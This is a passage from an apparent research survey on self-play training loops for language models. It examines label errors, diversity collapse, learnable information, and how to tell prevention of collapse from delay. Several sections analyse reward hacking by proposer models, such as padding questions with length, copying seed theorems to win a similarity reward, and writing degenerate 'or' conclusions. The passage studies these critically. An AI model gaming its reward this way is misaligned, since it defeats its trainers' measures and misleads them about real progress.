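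Collecting more votes wouldn't help. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out that if a model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, further samples only make that answer more likely to win the vote.

Yet R-Quest kept improving with wrong labels on nearly half of its valid questions, and R-Zero improved for three rounds while its labels got worse. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. One training update combines the effects of hundreds of questions, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the solver's response to that question. The combined effect of the errors depends on whether they push the model in the same direction. A hundred errors that do so have a hundred times the effect of a single error, while a hundred that push in unrelated directions have only about ten times the effect.

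They measured this using existing maths problems with known answers. In five models, majority votes and true answers pushed the model in the same direction, within the margin of error. They then deliberately corrupted the true labels. Reversing 30% of the rewards at random did not change the direction, but reversing 20% by a shared rule based on response length cut the agreement with the correct direction from 1 to 0.287. Reversing 31% this way made the agreement slightly negative.

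The case for validity overlooks that variety may limit the harm from wrong labels. If a solver always makes the same mistake when counting divisors, and half the batch is divisor questions, its wrong labels all push training in the same direction. In a more varied batch, the same number of wrong labels might largely cancel out. Wilson and colleagues themselves recommend fresh and diverse questions for this reason. However, they didn't test self-play, and their training runs were short. Even so, after 20 steps, majority-vote accuracy on MATH500 had risen from 74.7% to only 77.2% with voted labels, compared with 84.5% with true ones. Small errors can therefore accumulate from one update to the next.

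The variety would have to be in the mathematics, since varied wording doesn't stop a solver from repeating a mistake. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for fifteen rounds in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. Accuracy peaked in the fourth round and then declined, but two measures of varied wording gave no sign of the decline.

Variety can matter even when the questions are valid and nearly all the labels are right. In the experiments by Chauhan and colleagues, as correct labels weakened the solver's misreading of "at most *n*", it began to make a new mistake, often counting the nearest larger number as well when *n* wasn't in the list. By the third round, 18% to 38% of its responses to such cases were too high, although the old misreading would have given the right answer.

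Only 4 of the proposer's 10,924 questions were of this type. The training data therefore contained almost nothing to contradict the new rule, although Chauhan and colleagues haven't shown that this caused the mistake. A validity gate couldn't have supplied more of these questions, because it can only choose among those the proposer writes. When the researchers asked the proposer for questions in which *n* is missing from the list, it wrote none in the 2,061 attempts they could check. A copy of the model without the misreading wrote such questions 27% of the time.

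## The case that the loop needs material from outside

Like the validity gate, most of the remedies so far work only with questions that the proposer writes from its own weights. Some researchers think the solver will eventually stop learning from such a loop, however varied and valid the questions are. Their remedy is external conditioning, which gives the proposer documents, examples or target problems from outside the loop.

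### Rearranging what the model already contains

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, give the general argument. In self-play, one model writes the questions, answers them and often supplies the labels too. All of this comes from one source, the weights from the model's original training. In information theory, processing data can't add information to it. Anyone who had the weights and the sampler's random numbers could compute every question and answer in advance. The random numbers are new, but they contain no information about mathematics.

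The argument is hard to dispute for empirical facts. A model that has never seen the Moon's diameter can't learn it by asking itself. Mathematics is different, because the axioms already determine which theorems follow. AlphaZero learned its games from only the rules and a great deal of computation. If the argument applied to all learning in a closed loop, R-Zero could not have made its early gains.

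Liu, Qi and colleagues accept this, so they base their claim on learnable information instead. This is the part of a dataset that a learner with limited capacity and computing time can turn into reusable patterns. Among all the models *P* that fit within the learner's limits, they take the one that minimises

|*P*| + E[log 1/*P*(*X*)]

where *X* is the data. The first term is the length of the model's description, and the second is the number of bits it takes to encode the data using the model's predictions. For the best model, the first term is the learnable information and the second is whatever still looks random to the learner. The learnable information is the "epiplexity" that Dineen and colleagues measured in the vocabulary dropout experiments.

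As in those experiments, the estimate adds up how much higher a model's loss on each token was at first sight than it is after training on the data. The loss on a random digit is 3.32 bits both before and after training, so random digits contain no learnable information. A thousand copies of one question contain very little, because the model soon predicts the remaining copies perfectly. If a set of questions follows a pattern that takes time to learn, and the average loss falls from 1.5 bits per token to 1.0, then 1,000 tokens contain about 500 bits of learnable information. On this view, self-play can continue only as long as the loop keeps producing patterns that the solver hasn't yet learned.

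### What a limited learner can gain from rearrangement

The learner's limits are also why rearrangement can help. Suppose a proposer multiplies 101 by 103 and gives the solver the product, 10,403, to factor. The proposer has the answer because it started from the factors, while the solver has to find them. Practice on such problems can make a limited learner better at factoring, even though no new information has entered the loop. A learner with unlimited computing power would gain nothing, since the number determines its factors.

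Liu, Qi and colleagues support this with a theorem about one-way permutations, which are functions that give every input a different output and are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. With unlimited computation, the input and output can each be determined exactly from the other. For a learner with limited computation, the input is harder to predict from the output than the output is from the input, by at least *c* log *n* bits, where *n* is the length of the input and *c* is a constant.

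The theorem supports the point less well than the factoring example does. It shows that the reverse direction looks random to a limited learner, but not that practice would help. By definition, no efficient learner can reverse a one-way permutation. A solver gains only from tasks that are hard to reverse at first but have patterns it can learn. Liu, Qi and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that tasks too far beyond the solver look like noise to it.

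The argument therefore shows only that a closed loop isn't guaranteed to keep learning, not that it can't learn. It also doesn't predict when learning will stop. In small experiments with the kinds of task used in Absolute Zero, stronger proposers wrote tasks with more learnable information, though the amount fluctuated during self-play instead of rising steadily. As the solver's size increased, the amount first rose and then fell, which Liu, Qi and colleagues attribute to larger models memorising the data.

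They caution that few studies have validated the measure and that learnable patterns aren't always useful. For example, a model could learn the grammar of an invented language without getting better at maths. In the vocabulary dropout experiments, the stronger mask also raised the learnable information in the smaller model's questions but lowered its solver's accuracy.

### When the proposer runs out of usable tasks

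*Survive or Collapse* gives more direct evidence of a limit. When the execution gate was strict and both rewards were intrinsic, the loop stayed stable, but late in training only about 0.7% of the proposer's outputs entered the training pool. Since the proposer generated about 128 tasks per step, the pool gained less than one task each step on average.

In a second gated run, with both rewards grounded in true outputs, accuracy rose quickly for the first 160 steps, while the proposer was still contributing new problems. It rose more slowly until about step 440, as the solver replayed problems from the pool, and then stopped rising.

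Loosening the gate, up to a leak rate of 0.20, barely changed the share of outputs that entered the pool. The researchers conclude that there are too few tasks at the right difficulty for the solver. They suggest adding outside tasks from time to time, but didn't test this.

When suitable tasks run short, the model may have exhausted its knowledge, or the proposer may have narrowed to a few kinds of program although its weights once supported many others. Researchers could test this by having an early copy of the proposer write tasks for the late solver. If many of those tasks suited the solver, training had narrowed the proposer, and a better diversity signal might be enough. If almost none did, the case for outside material would be much stronger.

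### Writing questions from documents

In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both proposer and solver. As the proposer, it sees a passage of up to 5,992 tokens and writes a question with an answer taken from the passage. As the solver, it sees only the question, so the two roles have different information even though they share the same weights.

The solver answers each question eight times. If a share *p* of its answers is right, the proposer's reward is

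exp(−(*p*(1 − *p*) − 0.25)² / 0.02)

This score is 1 when four of the eight answers are right, 0.82 when two are, 0.37 when one is, and 0.04 when none or all are. A badly formatted question gets −0.1.

Training for 640 steps using 20,000 maths and general documents raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on eleven benchmarks from 35.8% to 44.9%. In the same evaluation, R-Zero reached 39.5% and Absolute Zero 40.7%. Liu, Jin and colleagues also tested their own loop without documents, and it reached 40.7%, compared with 43.9% when it had documents. The 3.2-point gap isn't precise, because the same model reached 44.9% with documents in the main result.

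This comparison doesn't show why the documents help, because the documents supply both the subject of a question and its correct answer. Without them, the model has to provide the answers too, and it probably makes more mistakes. An experiment could separate the two effects by letting the proposer read documents while the solver learns from answers chosen by majority vote.

The results for different kinds of document are more informative. The table shows averages over seven maths benchmarks and four general reasoning benchmarks, with R-Zero's averages calculated from its individual scores.

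| Proposer's material | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (R-Zero) | 45.0 | 29.9 |
| General documents | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Maths documents | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

When SPICE trained on only one kind of document, it did no better than R-Zero on the other kind of benchmark. Correct answers alone therefore don't improve reasoning in every subject, and the solver mostly gets better at the subjects it practises. R-Zero also practises maths, so SPICE's 8.4-point advantage from maths documents must have another cause, such as better problems or more reliable answers.

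Documents can provide material for reasoning problems as well as teach facts. One passage gives the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon. At step 50, the proposer used it to write a question about the Moon's diameter, which the solver can answer only by recalling the figure. At step 480, it used the same passage to write a question about an alien moon that exactly covers a star during an eclipse. The question gives the alien moon's diameter and distance, and specifies that the star is as large as the Sun. The passage provided the setting and the answer, but the solver has to recall only the Sun's diameter and can then find the distance to the star with a simple ratio.

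The reward has a loophole, though. Many of the questions are multiple choice with four options, so a solver that guesses is right a quarter of the time. If two of its eight guesses are right, the proposer gets a reward of 0.82. The proposer can earn most of the maximum by asking about a detail that nobody could know without the passage. It is prompted to write questions solvable without the document, but the reward checks only their format. Testing a much stronger model on a sample of the questions, without the passages, would show how many depend on guessing.

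The loop was still producing harder questions at the end of training. A solver frozen at step 200 answered 55% of that step's questions correctly but only 35% of the final proposer's. Over the same period, solver accuracy on questions from the step-200 proposer rose from 55% to 85%. This rise is the better evidence of learning, since the later questions could be harder just by being more obscure.

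### A small set of human examples

Like documents, human-written questions can keep a proposer from drifting. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds a few such questions to R-Zero.

Yu and colleagues first measured what happens without them. The diversity of two-word sequences in R-Zero's questions dropped from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps. It then rose, but the questions also became much longer, and longer questions contain more distinct word pairs. They therefore attribute the recovery to length and call it reward hacking. It resembles the padding in the GSM8K solutions, since extra text can also reduce a question's overlap with others and so lower R-Zero's repetition penalty.

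Their own method, R-Few, keeps this penalty, but its questions stayed about as long and varied as before, so the penalty can't be the whole cause of the padding. The human examples may help by showing the proposer what an ordinary question looks like.

R-Few takes its examples from WebInstruct, a dataset of 232,000 questions from the web. One version uses 1% of the questions (about 2,300) and the other uses 5% (about 11,600). The proposer's prompt for each new question contains zero to five randomly chosen examples. The solver also trains on the human questions, which get extra weight, alongside generated questions of medium difficulty. Training alternates between five proposer steps and ten solver steps for ten rounds.

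The table shows the average over nine benchmarks. General-Reasoner is a model trained on all of WebInstruct.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The larger model slightly outperformed General-Reasoner with a twentieth of the human data, while the smaller one remained well behind.

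It isn't clear that the examples in the prompt cause the improvement, because R-Few also gives the proposer some supervised training in the required format, selects questions by difficulty, and trains the solver directly on human questions with known answers. The published ablations remove other parts of the method but keep the human examples. In one of them, the larger model averaged 68.0 on maths with an untrained proposer, compared with 71.0 for the full method and 67.6 for R-Zero. An untrained proposer was therefore enough to match R-Zero when the loop had human questions. The ablations don't include a run that shows these questions to the proposer but never trains the solver on them, which would help isolate the effect of the prompt examples.

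Yu and colleagues write that human examples prevent a collapse in diversity, but in the caption to their main results they claim only that R-Few "delays" the plateau in performance. Both claims can be true, because the questions can stay varied while the solver's scores level off.

### Aiming at unsolved theorems

SPICE and R-Few both bring in correct answers along with new content. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) brings in problems without solutions. It uses 3,323 target theorems in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step of a proof, so a wrong proof never counts as right. A false theorem earns the proposer nothing because the solver can't prove it.

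In each round, the solver tries to prove every target eight times. For each target that it has never proved, the proposer reads the statement and writes a simpler, related theorem for the solver to practise on. A third copy of the model, called the Guide, scores this theorem as

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance to the target ranges from 0 to 5, and complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. The score can't go below zero, and it is zero if complexity is 3 or 4. The proposer's reward is the score multiplied by one minus the solver's success rate. The reward is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the batch.

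For example, a theorem with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundant assumptions gets a Guide score of 6. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the reward is 0.75 × 6, or 4.5. An equally difficult theorem whose conclusion joins several unrelated claims with "or" gets a reward of 0.

Bailey and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model specialised in Lean, for about 200 rounds, far longer than most self-play experiments. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets left 1,346 of them unsolved after 4 million attempts. Their method solved almost 10% of these after 8 million attempts, including those at the practice theorems. It also solved more targets in total than a model with 671 billion parameters, although the smaller model had more than a thousand attempts at each target and the larger one had four.

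To compare long-run performance, they fitted a curve to the share of targets solved at least once and estimated where it would level off. The estimate was 67.1% for the full method, 65.5% without the Guide, and about 60% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

They also removed both the targets from the proposer's prompt and the Guide from its reward. This proposer wrote many difficult theorems that the solver could prove, but the solver proved no more targets than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Lean checked these proofs too, so reliable answers weren't enough. Most of the benefit seems to come from the targets, since the version with targets but no Guide came within 1.6 points of the full method. Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, so the Guide's contribution is small and somewhat uncertain.

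However, the test favours the targets because it measures success on the theorems that the proposer saw. Practice on unrelated theorems might have made the solver better at other mathematics. Testing the solver on theorems that neither role had seen would show whether it did.

Without the Guide, the proposer degenerated even though it had targets. After about 4 million attempts, it began to write long conclusions full of alternatives joined by "or". More than 80% of its theorems then contained an "or", compared with less than 10% of the targets, and its conclusions were nearly ten times as long. With the Guide, both figures stayed close to those of the targets.

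This is partly what the Guide was designed to do. Bailey and colleagues had done a long test run, looked for flaws in the theorems, and written the Guide's instructions to penalise those flaws. The instructions specifically mention conclusions with several "or" clauses. A harder test would be whether the Guide could still catch these flaws if its instructions had been written before anyone had seen them.

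The outside targets and the Guide also couldn't make up for a solver whose answers had lost variety. When the researchers trained the solver with CISPO, a method related to GRPO, its entropy dropped quickly and it proved most theorems either every time or never. Almost nothing the proposer wrote then earned a reward, and the solver did no better in the long run than with CISPO alone. In the successful runs, the researchers trained the solver only on correct proofs of theorems it proved in at most half its attempts, which kept its entropy stable.

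### Copying the reference problem

The Guide judges a problem by reading it. *CompassPlay* instead estimates how training on the problem would affect the solver's performance on reference problems. Let *g* be the gradient of the solver's loss on a correct solution to the new problem, and *g*ᵣ the gradient of its loss on the reference solutions. A small training step of size η on the new problem reduces the reference loss by approximately

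η⟨*g*, *g*ᵣ⟩

This inner product also grows with the length of *g*, so the proposer could raise it without improving the direction. The reward therefore divides by both lengths, which gives the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

⟨*g*, *g*ᵣ⟩ / (‖*g*‖ ‖*g*ᵣ‖)

Suppose the solver has two parameters and the reference gradient *g*ᵣ is (1, 0). A problem with gradient (3, 4) has an inner product of 3 with *g*ᵣ but a cosine of 0.6, because much of its effect is in another direction. A problem with gradient (1, 0.1) has an inner product of 1 and a cosine of 0.995. The cosine favours the second problem, but a problem whose gradient is identical to *g*ᵣ would score even higher, at 1, and a copy of the reference problem can come very close to that score.

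This matters in the Lean experiments, which use the same 3,323 targets. The proposer sees a seed, a target the solver has already proved, and the seed's proof supplies the reference gradient. The proposer learned to copy the seed's statement. By the 75th round, 96% of the theorems eligible for a reward were copies, meaning that more than 80% of the distinct tokens in the theorem and its seed appeared in both. In a separate check of the 39th round, 77.5% were identical to their seeds apart from names and spacing.

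A proposer with an ordinary difficulty reward also saw seeds in its prompt, but by the 40th round less than 1% of its theorems were copies. The copying was therefore caused by rewarding the proposer for resembling outside material, not by showing it that material.

The remedy multiplies the cosine by 1 − *J*, where *J* is the share of tokens in common. A copy with a cosine of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.9 scores 0.095, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.4 and an overlap of 0.3 scores 0.28. Copies stayed below 0.5% from the 60th round to the 150th. The proposer could still have disguised copies by changing names, but a check of the 40th round showed that only 1.0% were pure renamings.

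The table compares the alignment reward, the novelty factor and their product. The last column shows how many more targets the solver had proved with each than with the difficulty reward, averaged over rounds 15 to 115.

| Proposer's reward | Copies in round 115 | Extra targets proved |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 71.2% | +3.1 |
| Novelty | 0% | −7.9 |
| Alignment × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

Rewarding novelty alone stopped the copying but gave the worst result. This fits the view that a diversity signal needs something to keep the questions useful. The differences are small, though, and each method ran only once. After 150 rounds, the solver had proved 2,031 targets with the combined reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. The combined reward reached 2,010 in 40% less computing time.

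The copying did surprisingly little harm. The solver kept attempting the unsolved targets in every round, so it still had real problems to learn from even when the proposer gave it almost nothing new. A loop like R-Zero's, in which the solver trains only on the proposer's questions, would lack this protection.

In the coding experiments, the proposer never saw the reference, so it couldn't copy it. The reference was 32 maths problems with solutions, while the proposer wrote tasks like those in Absolute Zero. The solver didn't train on the maths problems either. Over three runs, the solver averaged 58.41% on coding benchmarks, compared with 56.91% for Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, and 50.37% on maths, compared with 47.72%. The coding result is fairly convincing, but the maths scores varied too much between runs to be sure of the difference.

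This experiment is the cleanest evidence that a fixed anchor can help by itself. A Python executor provided the correct answers under both rewards, and no outside content entered the prompts or the training data. The reference problems affected only which tasks earned a reward. But training with the difficulty reward didn't collapse within the 200 steps, so the experiment doesn't test whether an anchor can prevent collapse.

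### Whether a finite supply only moves the limit

Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that adding a fixed collection of documents doesn't solve the problem, because the loop keeps training on the same material. They list SPICE among the methods that amount to fine-tuning on a corpus. But they also cite SPICE as evidence that a proposer can keep generating new and harder questions about an unchanging document.

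Both claims can be true over different lengths of time. SPICE drew 128 documents in each of its 640 steps, so it used each of the 20,000 documents about four times on average. The questions about the Moon show that a document can be more useful the second time than the first, but not how useful it would be the fortieth time.

In the Lean experiments, the estimated ceiling rose from about 60% to 67.1%, as one would expect if outside targets moved the limit without removing it. However, the fitted curve always levels off eventually, so it can estimate where a ceiling lies but can't prove that one exists. Some of the remaining targets may also be impossible, because software translated them from ordinary mathematics into Lean and GPT-5 mini may not have caught every translation error.

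A fixed set of targets doesn't guarantee that useful practice will continue either. When Bailey and colleagues kept the targets but stopped training the proposer, the solver soon learned most of what the proposer wrote, and the number of useful theorems fell. The proposer has to keep finding new ways to use the same targets. Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems will require the Guide to keep learning too, because what makes a theorem useful changes as the solver improves.

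In practice, a distant limit may be good enough. The web contains far more than 20,000 documents, so a loop could take in new ones for a long time. Liu, Qi and colleagues want the proposer to choose them by searching for material related to the solver's mistakes and disagreements. They acknowledge that this is difficult, because the model must first identify gaps in its own knowledge. For example, the answers of the model that misread "at most *n*" agreed with its own labels, so nothing would have prompted it to search for a correction.

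SPICE avoids this difficulty by drawing documents at random, so the proposer can't skew the selection towards its usual subjects. But the proposer still generates the questions, and it could turn every passage into another problem about ratios.

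## How to tell prevention from delay

If a loop's scores are still high when an experiment ends, the loop may have avoided collapse, or it may be declining more slowly than usual. The difference shows only if the run is long enough for a slow decline to appear. The table compares five of the main experiments on this point.

| Study | Model | Length | Scores at the end | Did training also optimise the diversity measure? |
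|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Diverse | Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base | 5 rounds (25 proposer steps and 75 solver steps) | Rising | Mostly |
| Dineen and colleagues, 75% of tokens available | Qwen3-8B-Base | 5 rounds | Highest in the last round | Only overlap in wording |
| Questioning the Questions (R-Quest) | Qwen3-4B-Base | 10 rounds (50 proposer steps and 150 solver steps) | Nearly flat, highest in the last round | No, but the definitions are almost the same |
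| Liu, Qi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 9 rounds | Solver's rewards higher than at the start | No |
| Bailey and colleagues | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | About 200 rounds (8 million proof attempts) | Rising | Partly |

The last column matters because a model can score better on a measure it trains on without becoming more varied. Three of R-Diverse's five diversity measures are computed directly from the embeddings in its reward, and a fourth uses those embeddings to choose which old questions to give GPT-4o. Only the fifth, the proposer's entropy, is independent of them.

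R-Quest's reward depends on a frozen copy of the base model, while GPT-5.6 Sol does the final count of question types. Using a separate model for the count is better than reusing the one behind the reward, but both models get nearly the same instructions about what makes two questions the same exercise. The count also covers only the first five rounds, so it doesn't show whether the questions stayed varied in the second half of the run.

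### How much delay a run can rule out

A diversity signal might only slow the decline by a constant factor. R-Zero peaks in its third round on Qwen3-4B-Base, so halving the speed of decline would move the peak to the sixth round. R-Diverse was still improving in its fifth round. This rules out a slowdown by a factor of less than 5/3 (about 1.7), but it doesn't distinguish a twofold slowdown from prevention.

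R-Quest had its best score in the tenth round, which rules out delay factors below about 3.3. A factor of five would put the peak in the fifteenth round, and nobody has run it that far. The last five rounds added only 0.28 points to its best score. This is enough for prevention, which only requires the solver to keep its accuracy, but the gain is too small to count as continued improvement.

Even two hundred rounds of theorem proving rule out only a delay by a factor of less than about two. In the version without the Guide (the model that scores practice theorems), the proposer's theorems did not degenerate until about 4 million attempts, and the full method ran for only about twice as long.

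These figures assume that a signal slows every stage of the decline by the same factor, which may be wrong. They are still a better guide than the number of rounds alone, because whether a run counts as long depends on how soon the same loop fails without the signal.

### Why two reports of R-Diverse disagree

R-Diverse's advantage over R-Zero depends heavily on who measured it. The table gives the maths averages for Qwen3-4B-Base from the R-Diverse paper and from the five-round rerun by Li, Huang and colleagues.

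| | R-Diverse's report | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 42.58 | 46.17 |
| R-Zero | 49.07 | 49.10 |
| OCNR | | 49.57 |
| R-Diverse | 52.59 | 49.82 |
| R-Diverse's lead over R-Zero | 3.52 | 0.72 |

The 3.52-point lead is R-Diverse's score after five rounds minus R-Zero's score after three. In the same report, the lead is 1.61 points when both have run for three rounds. It grows to 9.7 points when both have run for five, because R-Zero has collapsed by then. All three figures are correct, but only the last is evidence about collapse.

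The evaluations also differ. The same untrained model scores 3.59 points higher in the rerun. More than half of that difference comes from Minerva, where it scores 51.84% instead of 38.24%. Both studies use the same sampling rules, but Li, Huang and colleagues checked answers with Qwen3-32B, while Li, He and colleagues used GPT-4o.

R-Zero's trained solver scores almost the same in both studies, so the evaluation seems to affect mainly the untrained model's score. This may be because untrained models often find the right answer without presenting it in the required form, and one procedure gives more credit for such answers. If so, part of the apparent gain from self-play would come from practice with the format. R-Diverse gained 10.01 points over the untrained model in its own report and 3.65 in the rerun.

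R-Diverse scored 2.77 points lower in the rerun while R-Zero's score stayed the same, which a different grader can't easily explain. AMC and AIME 2024 account for more than half of the drop. These two small benchmarks also accounted for most of R-Diverse's improvement after the first round in the original report, so some of its original lead may have been luck.

The rerun may also not have been a fair test of R-Diverse. Li, Huang and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description, although the R-Diverse paper links to its code. They copied the published penalty weights, similarity thresholds and replay share, but other settings may have differed. R-Diverse lists a batch size of 128 for training the proposer, and *Questioning the Questions* lists 4. If both used 512 prompts per step, the proposer would get four updates per step in R-Diverse and 128 in *Questioning the Questions*,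 so even the number of steps isn't a reliable way to match two runs.

In both studies, the researchers may also have tuned their own method more carefully than the others.

In the rerun, R-Diverse scored 0.36 to 1.23 points higher than R-Zero in all three domains (maths, code and general reasoning) on both Qwen3-4B-Base and OctoThinker-3B. OCNR scored higher than R-Zero in four of these six comparisons, but lower in maths (28.12 against 28.25) and general reasoning on OctoThinker-3B. Because the six comparisons come from only two models, they are weak evidence that R-Diverse helps slightly and weaker evidence that OCNR does.

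### What a best score hides

The rerun reports each method's score from its best round, chosen separately for maths, code and general reasoning. A method's maths score could come from the third round and its code score from the fifth, so there may be no single model with both scores.

R-Quest's best maths score in five rounds was only 2.54 points above R-Zero's, but by the tenth round the gap was 17.32 points. R-Zero had fallen from its peak, which a table of best scores would not show.

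The rerun gives only the best scores for R-Diverse and OCNR, and the ten-round comparison leaves both methods out. The rerun casts doubt on how far their best scores exceed R-Zero's, but it doesn't test whether they go longer before declining. R-Diverse's claim to avoid the decline is still based on its own five-round experiment. No independent run of either method beyond five rounds seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

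Choosing the best round also inflates the score by chance. Suppose a solver's true ability never changes and each round's score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The best of five scores will then be about 1.2 points too high on average, and the best of ten about 1.5 points too high. If two methods are equally good, both of their best scores will be inflated, but the two would still typically differ by up to one point, which is more than R-Diverse's lead of 0.72.

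Dineen and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting only the final round, averaged over three runs. But the size of a final-round lead depends on where the researchers stop, since any method that hasn't collapsed by then looks impressive beside one that has. Publishing the score for every round solves both problems and takes almost no extra work.

### Nine rounds of rising rewards

Researchers usually monitor a training loop by its rewards. Liu, Qi and colleagues compared the rewards with learnable information, the amount of structure in the tasks that a model can learn by training on them. They trained Qwen2.5-3B for nine rounds with Absolute Zero's method and tracked the method's three types of task: induction (reconstructing the program), abduction (finding an input) and deduction (predicting the output).

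The solver's reward rose between the first and ninth rounds for all three types, from −0.296 to −0.150 for induction, from 0.147 to 0.941 for abduction and from −0.036 to 0.318 for deduction. The learnable information showed no such trend.

| Round | Induction | Abduction | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 48.8 | 146.2 |
| 2 | 76.7 | 49.4 | 156.3 |
| 3 | 458.9 | 49.2 | 148.9 |
| 4 | 459.6 | 162.5 | 157.4 |
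| 5 | 76.5 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| 6 | 76.7 | 177.6 | 45.2 |
| 7 | 462.1 | 181.3 | 151.7 |
| 8 | 77.2 | 183.3 | 151.8 |
| 9 | 474.3 | 49.2 | 160.0 |

The solver's rewards for induction were almost equal in the fifth and ninth rounds, at −0.157 and −0.150, but learnable information was six times as high in the ninth round. The reward is therefore a poor indicator of learnable information.

Liu, Qi and colleagues write that rewards rise for all three types of task, but the proposer's reward for abduction fell from −0.152 to −0.458. This drop would be expected if the tasks had become too easy, because the proposer's reward falls as the solver succeeds more often. A solver reward near its maximum can therefore be a warning that the solver may have little left to learn from the tasks.

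The measure also needs checking. The values for each type jump between a low band and a high one, with nothing in between, and a proposer's tasks seem unlikely to change so abruptly and then change back. The estimate comes from training a model on the tasks for several passes and choosing the pass that gives the shortest total description of the data. If that choice moves from an early pass to a later one, the estimate could jump even though the tasks have hardly changed. Repeating the estimate with a fixed number of passes would show how much of the instability comes from the method.

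The nine-round results also don't include benchmark scores, so they can't show whether the solver got worse when learnable information dropped. They are good evidence against relying on rewards, but not evidence that learnable information predicts collapse.

### Measures that miss a collapse

The theorem-proving experiments illustrate another reason rewards can look healthy. When the proposer without the Guide began to write long theorems full of alternatives, the number of theorems the solver could usefully train on went up, so the proposer scored better than ever by the loop's own measure.

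Token entropy can also stay high while the questions narrow. A proposer that always writes the same exercise, but independently fills each of ten gaps in it with one of four equally likely phrases, can produce 4¹⁰ (about a million) different texts and has 20 bits of entropy. A proposer that chooses evenly among 1,000 different exercises, each with fixed wording, has only about 10 bits, even though its exercises are far more varied. The rise in entropy that R-Diverse reports is therefore encouraging only if other measures also show more variety.

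A broad average can hide a collapse in the skill the loop trains. In the leak-rate experiments, accuracy on new tasks of the kind used in training fell almost to zero, while an average over a wider mix of tasks stayed above its starting value. A drop of 14 points on one of seven benchmarks doesn't lower the average if the other six rise by 2.4 points each.

Four kinds of measurement are harder to fool:

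- Functional diversity measures how much a fresh model learns from the questions. Dineen and colleagues found that it caught the unmasked proposer's early narrowing, which standard measures of wording missed. Between the first and second rounds, the difficulty of the smaller model's questions, on the scale of solver accuracy, went from 0.50 to 0.86. The gate's upper limit is 0.7, so the average question had become too easy to use.
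- A validity audit asks a separate model whether a sample of questions makes sense. A sample of 200 gives a margin of error of up to 7 percentage points, which is small beside R-Zero's fall from 76.5% to 39.5%. The later recovery to 49.0% is barely larger than chance would produce.
- An in-domain probe tests the solver on fixed problems of the kind it has been practising. R-Diverse's fifth solver answered 60.5% of the first round's questions correctly, compared with 55.0% for the first solver, so there was no sign that it had forgotten them.
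- A repeated-task count groups questions by what they require. Li, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol only the text of each question, hid the method and the round, and averaged the results over three random orders. The five most common types made up 24.0% of R-Quest's fifth-round sample and 69.0% of R-Zero's.

None of these is enough alone. A proposer could pass the audit with valid questions of a single type, or do well on the count with varied but unanswerable ones. Running the same count on the questions from the R-Diverse and OCNR reruns would be especially useful, because it would test their similarity measures with a judge that neither method trained against.

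### Estimating a ceiling

Running a loop for longer is expensive, so Bailey and colleagues also estimate where its progress would end. They count the share of target theorems that the solver has proved at least once and fit the curve

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)ᴮ)

where *C* is the number of attempts so far, *R*₀ is the starting share and *A* is the ceiling. At *C*ₘ attempts, the curve is halfway from the start to the ceiling, and *B* sets how sharply it bends. They leave out the first 100,000 attempts, when progress is unusually fast, and choose the values of *A*, *C*ₘ and *B* that bring the curve closest to the data.

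With invented values of *R*₀ = 50%, *A* = 67%, *C*ₘ = 1 million and *B* = 1, the curve reaches 58.5% after 1 million attempts and 65.1% after 8 million. Another curve with a ceiling of 70%, *C*ₘ = 1.55 million and *B* = 0.69 passes through the same two points. Between 300,000 and 8 million attempts, the curves stay within one percentage point of each other, although their ceilings differ by three points. At 80 million attempts, where nobody has data, they would differ by about two points.

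Bailey and colleagues tested the fit in two ways. In one test, they fitted 100 random halves of the data, and the estimated ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1%. This mostly tests the effect of noise, because each half still covers the whole run. In the other, which is closer to a real forecast, they removed the last 30% of the run, and the estimate fell by 1.6%. The estimate was therefore still rising as the run continued, so the final figure of 67.1% may also be too low.

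These fits all use a single run for each method, so they don't show how much the ceiling would vary across repeated training runs. That variation probably can't explain the gap of about 7 points between the full method and ordinary reinforcement learning, but it could explain the 1.6-point gap between the versions with and without the Guide.

The main problem with using the total number of theorems proved to detect collapse is that it can't fall. Theorems stay in the count once the solver has proved them, even if it can no longer prove any of them. The fitted formula can't describe a decline either. Bailey and colleagues also report the share of targets the solver proves within eight attempts in the current round. That share could fall, but it rose steadily, which is better evidence against collapse than the fitted ceiling.

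Fitting such a curve to R-Diverse's scores would be pointless because the curve has three adjustable values and the run has only five rounds. The last two gains on the smaller model were also nearly equal, at 0.95 and 0.96 points, so its scores showed no sign of levelling off that could be used to estimate a ceiling.

### A test that could settle the question

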